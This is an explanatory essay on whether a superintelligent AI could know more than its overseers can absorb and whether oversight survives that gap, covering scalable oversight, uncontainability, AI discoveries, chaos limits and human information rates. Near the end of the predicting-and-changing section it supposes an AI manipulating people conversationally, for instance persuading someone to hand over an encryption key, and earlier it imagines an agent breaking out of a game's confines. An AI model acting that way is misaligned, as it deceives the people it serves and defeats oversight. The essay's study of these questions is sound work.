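# Whether a superintelligent AI could know more than its human overseers can share, and whether oversight could survive the gap

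## The argument and the terms it uses

Oversight of an AI system means judging and correcting its outputs and actions, before or after they take effect. People still do much of this directly. They read the answer, run the code, or look at a proposed payment, then approve or refuse it. These checks work well when the checker could have done the task, or can at least recognize a good result on sight. For about a decade, researchers have studied what to do when neither is true, under the name of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two different definitions of the term. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked how to make a limited amount of human oversight go far enough in training an AI model. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were asking how to supervise systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. According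 to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody has documented a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production.

A pessimistic argument holds that no method of this kind can work for ever, because an advanced system will know things that it cannot get across to the people judging it. In steps:

1. An AI system can come to know far more about the world than its overseers do, and there is no bound on how much more.
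2. What the system knows reaches its overseers mainly through human language.
3. Human language carries little, and its words may fail to pick out what the system has learned.
4. Overseers need that knowledge in order to judge the system's conduct.
5. So the gap in knowledge grows without bound, and oversight fails.

In this argument, a system knows something when it holds the information and its answers or actions depend on it. The system does not have to be conscious.

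### Where the argument comes from, and the replies to it

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defends one of the strongest versions of the argument in print. He claims that some decisions by superintelligent systems will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that there will be accurate explanations that no human can fully understand. His example is a mortgage lender's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred, with the network's weights, would be useless to the applicant, but an explanation naming only the top two would be inaccurate, since the other 98 contributed and could have changed the decision. He generalises this with a counting argument. There are fewer short strings than long ones, so no method can shorten every message without losing information.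 He concludes that some decisions will have no exact explanation much shorter than the model that made them.

The counting is sound, but it applies only to exact explanations. An applicant who wants to know whether she was refused a loan because of her age can ask the lender to change only her age and run the network again. Yampolskiy also remarks that people cannot explain how they recognise faces, which slightly weakens his argument, because people still manage to oversee one another.

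Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises a similar worry from political theory. Legislatures already delegate to central banks and constitutional courts that know more than they do. Rost argues that this works because the legislature can watch the results, assess them and take the power back, which is possible only between minds of roughly comparable ability. Rost then imagines a superintelligent body with limited governing powers and finds structural failures on four of six tests. One is legitimacy, because citizens could not follow the reasons for the body's decisions. This case is more extreme than the argument above requires, since most AI systems that need overseeing do not govern anybody, but it shows why premise 4 is appealing.

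Each step in the argument has a standard reply. The reply to the claim of unlimited knowledge is that intelligence cannot make up for missing data or computing power, so the system's knowledge has limits too. The reply to the second premise is that overseers don't learn only from what the system tells them. They also learn by watching results, running tests and examining the network itself.

The reply to the premise about language is that people can find near-equivalents for unfamiliar concepts, or learn the concepts and name them. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call these bridging and integration, and expect some form of communication to be possible even with a system whose concepts differ from ours. Similarly, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, showed mathematically that two parties who begin by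 misunderstanding each other can still reach a goal, provided they can sense whether they are making progress towards it. That condition is hard to meet when the harm from a bad action would show up late.

Some measurements partly support each side. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested how well one language model could convey a concept to another in words, with no human participants. The models conveyed 321 of 1,270 concepts, and larger models looked likely to convey another 884. The remaining 65, about one in twenty, could not be conveyed even in the projected limit. Most of the optimism therefore depends on extrapolation, since three-quarters of the concepts cannot be conveyed today.

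The reply to premise 4 is that an overseer can judge an AI's conduct without sharing the knowledge behind it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a user accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that human reviewers stop reading every change an AI makes to a program and instead approve a much shorter list of decisions that the changes must respect. The paper labels this proposal as opinion and reports no trial of it in that passage.

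The conclusion has a weakness even if one accepts everything before it, because the gap can grow entirely in matters that do not affect what the overseer has to decide.

### Knowing more is not the same as being beyond understanding

Much of the argument's force comes from conflating four things. One party may know more facts than another, have concepts the other lacks, be more capable (get more done), or be impossible to understand.

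Consider a doctor who proposes a drug for high blood pressure. She knows thousands of facts about it that her patient does not, and she thinks with concepts he has never met, such as the enzyme the drug blocks. She is also far better than he is at choosing a treatment. None of this puts her beyond his understanding. She can tell him that the drug will probably bring his pressure down, that it gives some people a dry cough, and that another drug seldom does. He can ask what happens if he takes nothing. He can see a second doctor, and after a month he can read his pressure off a cuff at home. If he is curious about the enzyme she can explain it, and then he has a concept that he lacked in the morning. (Whether an AI system could have concepts that no explanation would convey, which Cappelen and Dever call alien content, is a further question.)

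The doctor's case shows only that knowing more facts does not make someone impossible to understand. Doctor and patient have the same kind of body and speak the same language, and the doctor answers to a licensing board. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a language model has none of this, takes no part in the shared practices that give human words their meaning, and is accountable for nothing it says. On that view, people and models never fully understand each other. But the paper grants that people can interpret a model's output, find it useful and reason with it, which may be most of what matters for an overseer.

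An overseer can also be more capable than the agent it oversees without knowing everything that agent knows. An editor may be a much better writer than the author whose manuscript she is reading and still miss that he copied chapter three from a forgotten novel. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states the general problem. A strong agent B scores the work y of a weaker agent A, and A tries to get the highest score it can. This gives A the right incentive if B's score B(y) estimates the true worth U(y) so well that A cannot predict the score's errors. B may not meet this condition even though it is smarter than A, because A may know something about y that B has no easy way to find out.

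Capability is also not a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that doing very well on one kind of test doesn't justify assuming broad ability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues on how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between overseer and system. A finding about that gap applies to a gap in knowledge only if the two gaps change together, and in the editor's case they don't.

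Claims that a system is impossible to understand also need checking, because some only mean that people lack certain facts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "strong uncontainability" to describe an agent whose strategies people would not recognise as effective, even if shown them, without further facts, which people can sometimes learn.

### Overseers, gaps and reference

The *overseer* is the person or institution, with whatever tools it has, that must judge whether an AI system's conduct is acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what human overseers need: authority to step in, the relevant skills, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination when several of them share the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar list: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority, and a means of changing the outcome. It adds that nobody has to understand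 every internal computation. Knowledge is only one of these requirements, and oversight can fail because others are missing.

An institution's knowledge is what its members can pool. No one at a drug regulator knows everything that its chemists, statisticians and inspectors know between them. Similarly, when people use a second AI system to check the first, the people and the second system together are the overseer, and the second system's knowledge counts as the overseer's to the extent that it informs the verdict. This could greatly shrink the gap between the overseer and the first system, but it also opens a gap between the people and the second system. The same argument applies to that new gap unless the people have good reason to rely on the second system.

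The *knowledge gap* is what the AI system knows about the world and its overseers do not. The *relevant gap* is the part of the knowledge gap that would change an overseer's verdict. In the doctor's surgery, the knowledge gap is enormous, but the relevant gap may be the single fact that the manufacturer is paying her to prescribe this drug. The patient would understand that at once, but he doesn't know to ask, since nobody can list the facts they are missing. Experiments on AI oversight have found much the same problem. In one set-up, which researchers call consultancy, an adviser argues for an answer and a less informed judge questions the adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that when both parties were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The judges could have understood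 the evidence if they had seen it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses "oversight gap" to mean something different from either of these: the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. A company that skips its reviews to save money has this kind of gap even if its staff know everything the system knows. The paper also defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Because that definition includes understanding, it makes something close to premise 4 true by definition. The plainer definition, judging and correcting, leaves open the disputed question of how much an overseer has to understand.

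*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing or kind of thing it picks out. Two speakers have *shared reference* when their uses of a word pick out the same thing. This requires much less than shared knowledge. A patient and his doctor both mean his kidneys by "your kidneys", even if she knows far more about them and he could not say exactly where they are. Shared reference cannot be taken for granted with an AI system. Cappelen and Dever point out that a program can print the sentence "Lucie is high risk" without its output meaning that Lucie is high risk. Or suppose that a diagnostic system labels scans "malignant", but is in fact responding to a smudge that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Perhaps the label means malignancy and is often wrong, or perhaps it refers to the smudge. Philosophers disagree about what would settle this. Either way, a doctor who reads the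 label as a report of cancer is misled, and cannot tell this from the word itself.

### What "without bound" could mean

The first premise needs a measure of the knowledge gap, so let G(t) be its size at time t, counted in facts or in bits. Someone who calls the gap unbounded may only mean that G(t) is very large. They may also mean that it grows forever, so that G(t + 1) > G(t) at every step, but a quantity can grow forever and still stay below a fixed limit, as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... stays below 1. In the mathematical sense, the gap is unbounded if it eventually exceeds any fixed limit, meaning that for every number N there is a time t at which G(t) > N.

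Yampolskiy argues differently, from the number of states a mind can have. A human mind has finitely many, while there are infinitely many possible minds, some with far more states than a human mind could match one for one. There is therefore no limit to how far *some* possible mind could exceed a human one, but it does not follow that any single system will keep growing, and a machine built of finite parts also has finitely many states.

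*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the "merely very large" reading with simulations that compare a superintelligent agent with three weaker ones. The superintelligent agent's theoretical maximum advantage over them is 9, 100 and 1,000 times respectively. In the hardest digital scenario without constraints, its advantage was 8.6, 54.5 and 77.2 times. Adding chokepoints to the scenario reduced the largest advantage to 18 times. The ceiling is built into the model's equations and rises as the weaker agent gets weaker. The results give reason to doubt that a huge difference in intelligence must bring an equally huge advantage, but they don't put a limit on knowledge because they measure only performance.

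The argument needs a relevant gap that outgrows the overseers' means of closing it. The size of the total gap does not settle whether there will be one, even if that gap is "unbounded" in the strictest sense. A system that only records the temperature of an empty warehouse every second, with endless storage and nobody reading the log, would eventually have a knowledge gap larger than any limit, but the overseers' verdicts would not change. If the overseers don't know that a lorry's brakes have failed, however, that one missing fact is enough to make approving its departure a disaster.

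## How an AI system could know more than its overseers, and where its knowledge runs out

Some facts that an overseer lacks are easy to act on once learned, such as the fact that a lorry's brakes have failed. Others pose a harder problem, because without them the overseer can examine a plan and still not see what it would do. Yudkowsky's idea of strong uncontainability concerns such plans, and he illustrates it with an air conditioner.

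### A blueprint from the wrong century

A strongly uncontainable agent's plans would look to us the way the blueprint of an air conditioner would look to a householder of the 10th century. If he tried to guess how people a thousand years later cool their homes, he could come up with some sensible ideas, such as building higher up or leading a stream through the house. He could not come up with the air conditioner, however long he thought, because it depends on physics that nobody had yet worked out. Even with the blueprint in front of him, he would have no reason to expect cold air from a fan, some coiled pipe and a pump until someone told him how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure and how electricity can drive a motor.

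This differs from ordinary unpredictability. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that nobody could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, since anyone who could would play as well as Deep Blue. But its opponents knew the rules and could recognise checkmate. The entry also notes that an AI less capable than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among possibilities they find hard to work through.

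The air conditioner blueprint would stop baffling the householder if someone explained it or switched the machine on. Even without knowing any physics, he would believe that it worked after a minute in front of a running unit. Similarly, an overseer who cannot assess a plan in advance may still be able to assess it afterwards, which is good enough when the plan can be tried on a small scale and undone. But seeing that something works does not always reveal its harms. Air conditioners and refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons from the 1930s, and decades of use gave no hint that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked that out only in 1974.

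Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect strong uncontainability from a very capable AI. First, some domains are rich and only partly understood. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising, so there are probably more to come. Second, people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th century, although they had the same kind of brain as the people who lived in it, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have the laws of nature right.

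The record is hard to dispute, but it does not show that intelligence alone made the difference. In the thousand years between the householder and the air conditioner, people also invented the thermometer and the vacuum pump and ran a great many experiments. A brilliant mind in the 10th century would still have had to build the instruments.

On the other side, what we already know gives us reasons to expect limits. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they follow from the underlying physics, so we can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. An overseer could reject a proposal to do so without knowing anything else the agent knows. (Physicists have made gold from lead, but they used particle accelerators.) Yudkowsky also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations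 in such a large and old universe. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, their absence would be even harder to explain. He treats this as weak evidence that even the most powerful agents have limits.

Tic-tac-toe is the clearest case of a domain where an agent cannot surprise us. Even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, so no agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain. Arbital cautions that this holds only while the agent is confined to the game. If it could use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have options beyond the game's legal moves.

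In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, David Manheim observes that people can watch AlphaZero's chess games and mostly follow what it is doing, even though the program is far stronger than any human. He is less sure about move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. He thinks it may have been beyond human understanding, or may just have been a new style that players could learn.

Yudkowsky leaves open whether there could be knowledge that nobody could explain to us, even after we had seen it work. The householder could have learned how an air conditioner works from a patient teacher, but a chimpanzee can feel the cold air and still be unable to learn about compressors, however much anyone explains.

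### What AI systems have found that people had not

Besides the thought experiment, there are now some real discoveries. In an early one from 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 280,000 patients (*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*). Among other things, the network could tell men from women. Given one photograph of each, it could tell which was which about 97 times in 100. Eye doctors had been looking at such photographs for over a century without noticing that they could reveal a patient's sex.

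Each patient's sex was in the medical records, but nobody had known that the photograph also contained it, and at first nobody could say where. The researchers' maps of what the network attended to did little to narrow the search, because they highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, which are most of the visible features.

Later work found some of the cues. In 2020, Yamashita and colleagues measured features that people can see, such as the colour around the optic disc and the angles of the vessels, in 112 healthy volunteers. Given a man and a woman, a simple statistical model using these features would tell which was which about 78 times in 100. Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, studied images of what a network had responded to and proposed 14 differences between male and female retinas. Nine held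 up on a fresh set of photographs, and five of those held up on another. Male eyes, for example, had longer and more branching vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level and afterwards did much better. A short lesson could therefore pass on part of the network's knowledge to doctors. The gap between 78 and 97 suggests that more cues remain to be found, although the two figures come from very different groups of patients.

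It can be hard to tell whether a mathematical discovery is new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems from the site. The model had actually found the answers in published papers. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers, so the answers were new to him and to OpenAI.

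Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed a test that avoids this confusion, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially difficult and interesting. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300, no human help and no internet access. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts with bigger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra settled five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

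These five answers were new to everyone, including Bloom. The oldest problem, from 1931, is to find the smallest N for which there are n whole numbers, none larger than N, such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) satisfy the condition with N equal to half of 2ⁿ, and the best construction before Astra's reduced this to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction of 2ⁿ is a lower limit for N, contrary to what Erdős believed.

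People understand some of the answers much better than others. Astra also proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which says that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree-shaped network on k points. The proof is short enough to outline here. If a network has m links, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways to put all n points in order and then mark a later point that has a link to the first. Astra's argument shows that if the network lacks some tree on k points, there can be at most (k − 2)n! of these ways. So m is at most (k − 2)n/2, and a network with more links than that must contain every such tree. Mathematicians had failed to find this argument for more than sixty years, yet they can follow it. Another of the five proofs, about how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern, is much harder, and Bloom expects that people will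 take some time to understand it properly.

It is also unclear how many of the ideas in the proofs are new. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a new idea. But some AI solutions have clearly taught mathematicians something. Quanta Magazine describes one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems.

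The systems have kept improving. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, called AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon". According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of its 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### The disputed enzyme

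The third case is much messier. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced that the company's AI model, Claude, had made a discovery in biology with only high-level direction from scientists. The scientists had told it to search public DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and produced reports on the 20 most promising candidates.

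In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed an unusual stretch of DNA next to the gene for one of these enzymes. It repeated at regular intervals, somewhat like the DNA behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The usual software sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of anomalies. Human experts can catch them, but no human can read that much DNA. The team named the system ART and found in laboratory tests that the virus turns the repeats into a set of separate RNA molecules during infection.

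Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme was already known, and that the claimed novelty lies in the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* traces the enzyme to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology*, which also described a stretch of DNA beside it that codes for no protein. By this account, Claude noticed the repeats and recognised that the three parts belong together.

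Another team may already have known even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding matched his team's work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he discovered the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The team had not published any of this work, but Mestre had uploaded drafts to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

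Mestre told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he thinks the search more likely involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" suggests, though he does not claim to have proof that Anthropic used his work. If his dates are right, one group in Copenhagen already knew about the system and everyone else learned of it from Anthropic. Nobody, including Claude, knows what the system does.

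A later announcement from Anthropic followed a similar pattern. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude searched 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the vault protein in many groups of bacteria. In animal cells, this protein forms hollow, barrel-shaped particles. The biochemist Edward Marcotte was not surprised by the finding, because earlier studies had suggested it. He thought the real advance was the laboratory work, in which seven of the bacterial and viral proteins assembled into vault-like particles.

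In biology, most of AI's extra knowledge has come from reading more than people have time to read. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein told CNN that AI is good at finding needles in haystacks, where students would get tired or bored. A company can also easily spread what one agent learns by copying its network's weights, the numbers that store this knowledge, to as many machines as it likes.

None of these finds is much like the air conditioner. Once somebody pointed out the repeats, any biologist could see them. But this is weak evidence against strong uncontainability, because we only hear about discoveries that people have recognised. If a system had proposed something whose value nobody could see, its users would probably have dismissed it as a mistake.

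### Where more intelligence stops helping

ART also shows a limit to what an AI can learn by thinking. Claude could read the DNA, but it could not tell from the sequence what the system does for the virus, and finding out will take months of laboratory work. Thinking longer may suggest better experiments, but someone still has to run them to get the results. Some facts cannot be recovered at all because the evidence is gone. If nobody recorded what Erdős ate on a particular morning in 1931, and nothing else about the world today depends on it, no intelligence can work it out.

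Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that this could be true of some conjectures on their list. Computing power also limits what an AI can find out. A strong encryption key, for example, may be one of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far too many for any machine to try.

The best-studied limit concerns the future. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and all the forces acting on them, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer him with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the measurement of the starting state is off by δ, then after a time t the forecast is off by about δe^(λt), where λ is a number that says how fast errors grow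 in that system. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size one can tolerate, which happens at about

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / δ).

The range of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so even much better measurements extend it only slightly. If forecast errors double every day, thermometers accurate to a hundredth of a degree keep the error below five degrees for about nine days. Thermometers a million times more accurate would add only twenty days, since twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. Forecasting a year ahead would require knowing today's temperatures to about 110 decimal places.

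The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful simulation at about ten days, after which the average weather for the date is a better forecast. Better models and more data can extend that limit somewhat, but not indefinitely, because quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements, and in a chaotic system even an error the size of an atom eventually matters.

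This caps a part of the knowledge gap. Suppose an AI system and its overseer are forecasting the same chaotic system with equally good models. If the overseer's initial error is R times larger, the AI can see further ahead by (1/λ) ln R, whatever tolerance they choose. With R at a million, that is still only twenty doubling times. Beyond the AI's horizon, neither of them can do better than the long-run averages, which the overseer can look up. (A more capable system might know the averages better. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves shift unpredictably, and then nobody knows them.)

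The cap applies only to forecasts, so the AI can still learn more about what already exists as it gets more sensors and reads more DNA.

### Predicting the world and changing it

A system can control something that it cannot predict far ahead. A thermostat cannot forecast the weather, but with an air conditioner it can keep a house at 20 degrees through a heatwave that no meteorologist predicted. It measures the temperature, corrects it and measures again. Each correction only has to hold until the next one, so the forecast horizon matters little as long as it is longer than the time between corrections. Chaotic systems can even be easy to steer, because a tiny push has a large effect. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in 1990 that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system to a regular path.

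A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the same objection. He says that people with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans rather than predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would choose plans that do not depend on such predictions. He also points out that the essay sets out to question whether there is "ample headroom" above human ability, but argues that a superintelligence would not know everything. There could be ample headroom even if that is true. An agent could be no better than we are at predicting next month's weather and still design far better aircraft than we can.

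Being able to predict something also doesn't mean being able to change it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but they can't prevent it. An engineer can know that a bridge will collapse without knowing how to save it.

Predicting people may be the most important case for oversight. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, and they suggest that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. It would probably rule out a script written months in advance, but manipulation doesn't require one. A con artist doesn't know what his victim will say in ten minutes, so he listens and adjusts. An AI system could do the same in a long conversation, and one that talks to a million people needs to succeed with only a few of them. It could even obtain an encryption key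 that no machine could guess, by persuading somebody who knows the key to give it away.

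## How much knowledge human language can carry

An AI company can pass on what one network has learned by copying its weights to other machines, but people have to teach each other mostly in words, which takes much longer. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives this as a main reason for thinking machines are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. If he is right, an AI system could learn things in a day that would take lifetimes to explain to its overseers.

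### Copying weights and teaching in sentences

Hinton has in mind many identical copies of one network, each training on different data. Each copy computes how to adjust its weights to learn from its own data. The copies then average these adjustments and all apply the result, so each one also learns from data that only the others processed. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he claims that this makes the copies millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

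In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) *Hinton*, a set of online notes on one of his lectures, says people convey about 100 bits per sentence. Second-hand notes are a weak source, but a rough calculation gives the same figure. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a sentence of 20 five-letter words carries about 100.

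People cannot share knowledge by averaging the connection strengths in their brains, because no two brains have the same wiring. The connection strengths that store a surgeon's skill would be useless in a student's brain. Hinton makes the same point about computers that, like brains, learn by exploiting the quirks of their own hardware. A younger machine can acquire an older one's knowledge only by learning to imitate its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

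Comparing bit counts exaggerates the difference. A trillion bits of weight adjustments contain less than a trillion bits of new knowledge, since many copies will have learned much the same things. Averaging also works only between copies of the same network. Two companies' models with different designs would have to learn from each other's outputs, as a student learns from a teacher. Overseers can also benefit from copying, because a second copy set to check the first starts with everything the first learned in training. But the second copy may share the first's faults, and it still has to report to people in words.

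### How fast people speak and take things in

The best-known measurement of how fast speech conveys information comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages, removed the longer pauses and counted syllables per second. They also used large collections of written text to estimate how hard it is to guess each syllable from the one before it in the same word. By this measure, a syllable carries 4.8 bits of information in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese. People tend to speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less, so the languages convey information at similar rates, averaging about 39 bits a second.

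A reader of Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019) pointed out that the sample leaves out the third to seventh most widely spoken language families, and that all its Indo-European languages come from Europe. Another asked whether the count includes intonation and gesture, which can change what a sentence means. A third noted that information in this mathematical sense has nothing to do with meaning. A list of random surnames would score higher than a clear warning of the same length, because it is harder to guess. Coupé and colleagues did find that languages with more bits per syllable need fewer syllables to express the same content, so their measure is a fair way to compare languages, but it doesn't show how many useful facts a listener gets per second.

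The bigger problem here is that 39 is too high. Anyone who hears "once upon a" knows that the next word is "time", but the method ignores earlier words and counts "time" as if it could have been almost anything. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) account for more of this predictability by using the estimate of one bit per character. At a comfortable lecturing speed of 160 words a minute, that gives about 13 bits a second.

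Zheng and Meister find similar rates in many other activities. An expert typist manages about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded took 5.5 seconds to memorise which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements a cube was in, which is 65 bits, or about 12 a second. People have memorised the order of a pack of cards at 18 bits a second, and a string of ones and zeros at 5. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45. Zheng and Meister summarise these rates as roughly 10 bits a second, and say that many of their numbers could be off by a factor of two.

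Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei's objection that the count omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including those would give a vastly higher rate. But Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, and judging an AI system's conduct is a conscious task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. A typist adds information by pressing a different key, but not by pressing the same key harder. This is also the right way to count for an overseer, because she needs only the differences that would change her verdict.

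If Zheng and Meister are right, the bottleneck is how fast people think, rather than language. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to give the brain a faster connection to computers, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that he could use a telephone instead. If so, neither a richer language nor a brain implant would help overseers much.

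### A working life of listening

Suppose someone listens to an AI system for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years. That is 288 million seconds, and if the system speaks at 39 bits a second, she would hear about 11 billion bits. A network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 trillion bits. She would need about 1,400 such careers to hear that many.

Each weight takes up 16 bits, but most of that space does not hold knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on made-up facts in a form like "USA, capital, Washington D.C." and found that the models could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, even when each weight took up only 8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight. These estimates count only information that can't be predicted,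 so speech at 13 bits a second is a fairer comparison than speech at 39.

| Bits counted per weight | Total for a trillion weights | Careers needed at 39 bits a second | Careers needed at 13 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (storage space) | 16 trillion | 1,400 | 4,300 |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 trillion | 320 | 960 |
| 2 (*Physics of Language Models*) | 2 trillion | 180 | 530 |

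One correction raises the estimate and the other lowers it, and the best estimate is between 500 and 1,000 careers of listening. One person could not do this, but a large regulator employs more than 1,000 people. Together, its staff could hear everything a trillion-weight network had stored. However, the listening would take 40 years, by which time much of the knowledge would be out of date, and the staff would still have to tell one another what they had heard. *Physics of Language Models* calculates that a smaller network, with 7 billion weights, can store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Four people could hear that much in their working lives.

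Counting knowledge as separate facts, as these sums do, exaggerates how much an overseer would have to hear. Ohm's law takes one sentence to state, and anyone who can multiply can use it to work out the voltage across any simple resistor from its resistance and the current. But some knowledge, such as how a network recognises a face, is hard to put into sentences at all, and the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits don't measure how long it would take to explain.

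### When the gap grows without limit

Even a vast network holds a finite amount, so the table does not show that the knowledge gap is unbounded. For that, the system has to go on learning. Suppose it learns things its overseers don't know at a rate of a bits a second, and people can take in what it tells them at c bits a second. If the gap starts at G(0), then after t seconds it is

G(t) = G(0) + (a − c)t.

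If a is greater than c, the gap exceeds any limit N once t is greater than (N − G(0))/(a − c). With a at 1,000 bits per second and c at 10, a gap that starts at zero reaches a trillion bits in about 32 years. This is the strictest sense of "without bound" that matters to the pessimistic argument, and it requires only a constant difference between the two rates.

The formula assumes that the system never runs out of storage space. At 2 bits per weight, a network with a trillion weights is full at 2 trillion bits, so the company has to keep adding weights or outside storage. The formula also assumes that the overseers learn only from the system and never forget. If n people listen to different things, together they can take in up to nc bits a second, but a company can usually add computers more easily than a regulator can train staff. So the overall gap will probably keep growing as long as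 companies keep building bigger systems.

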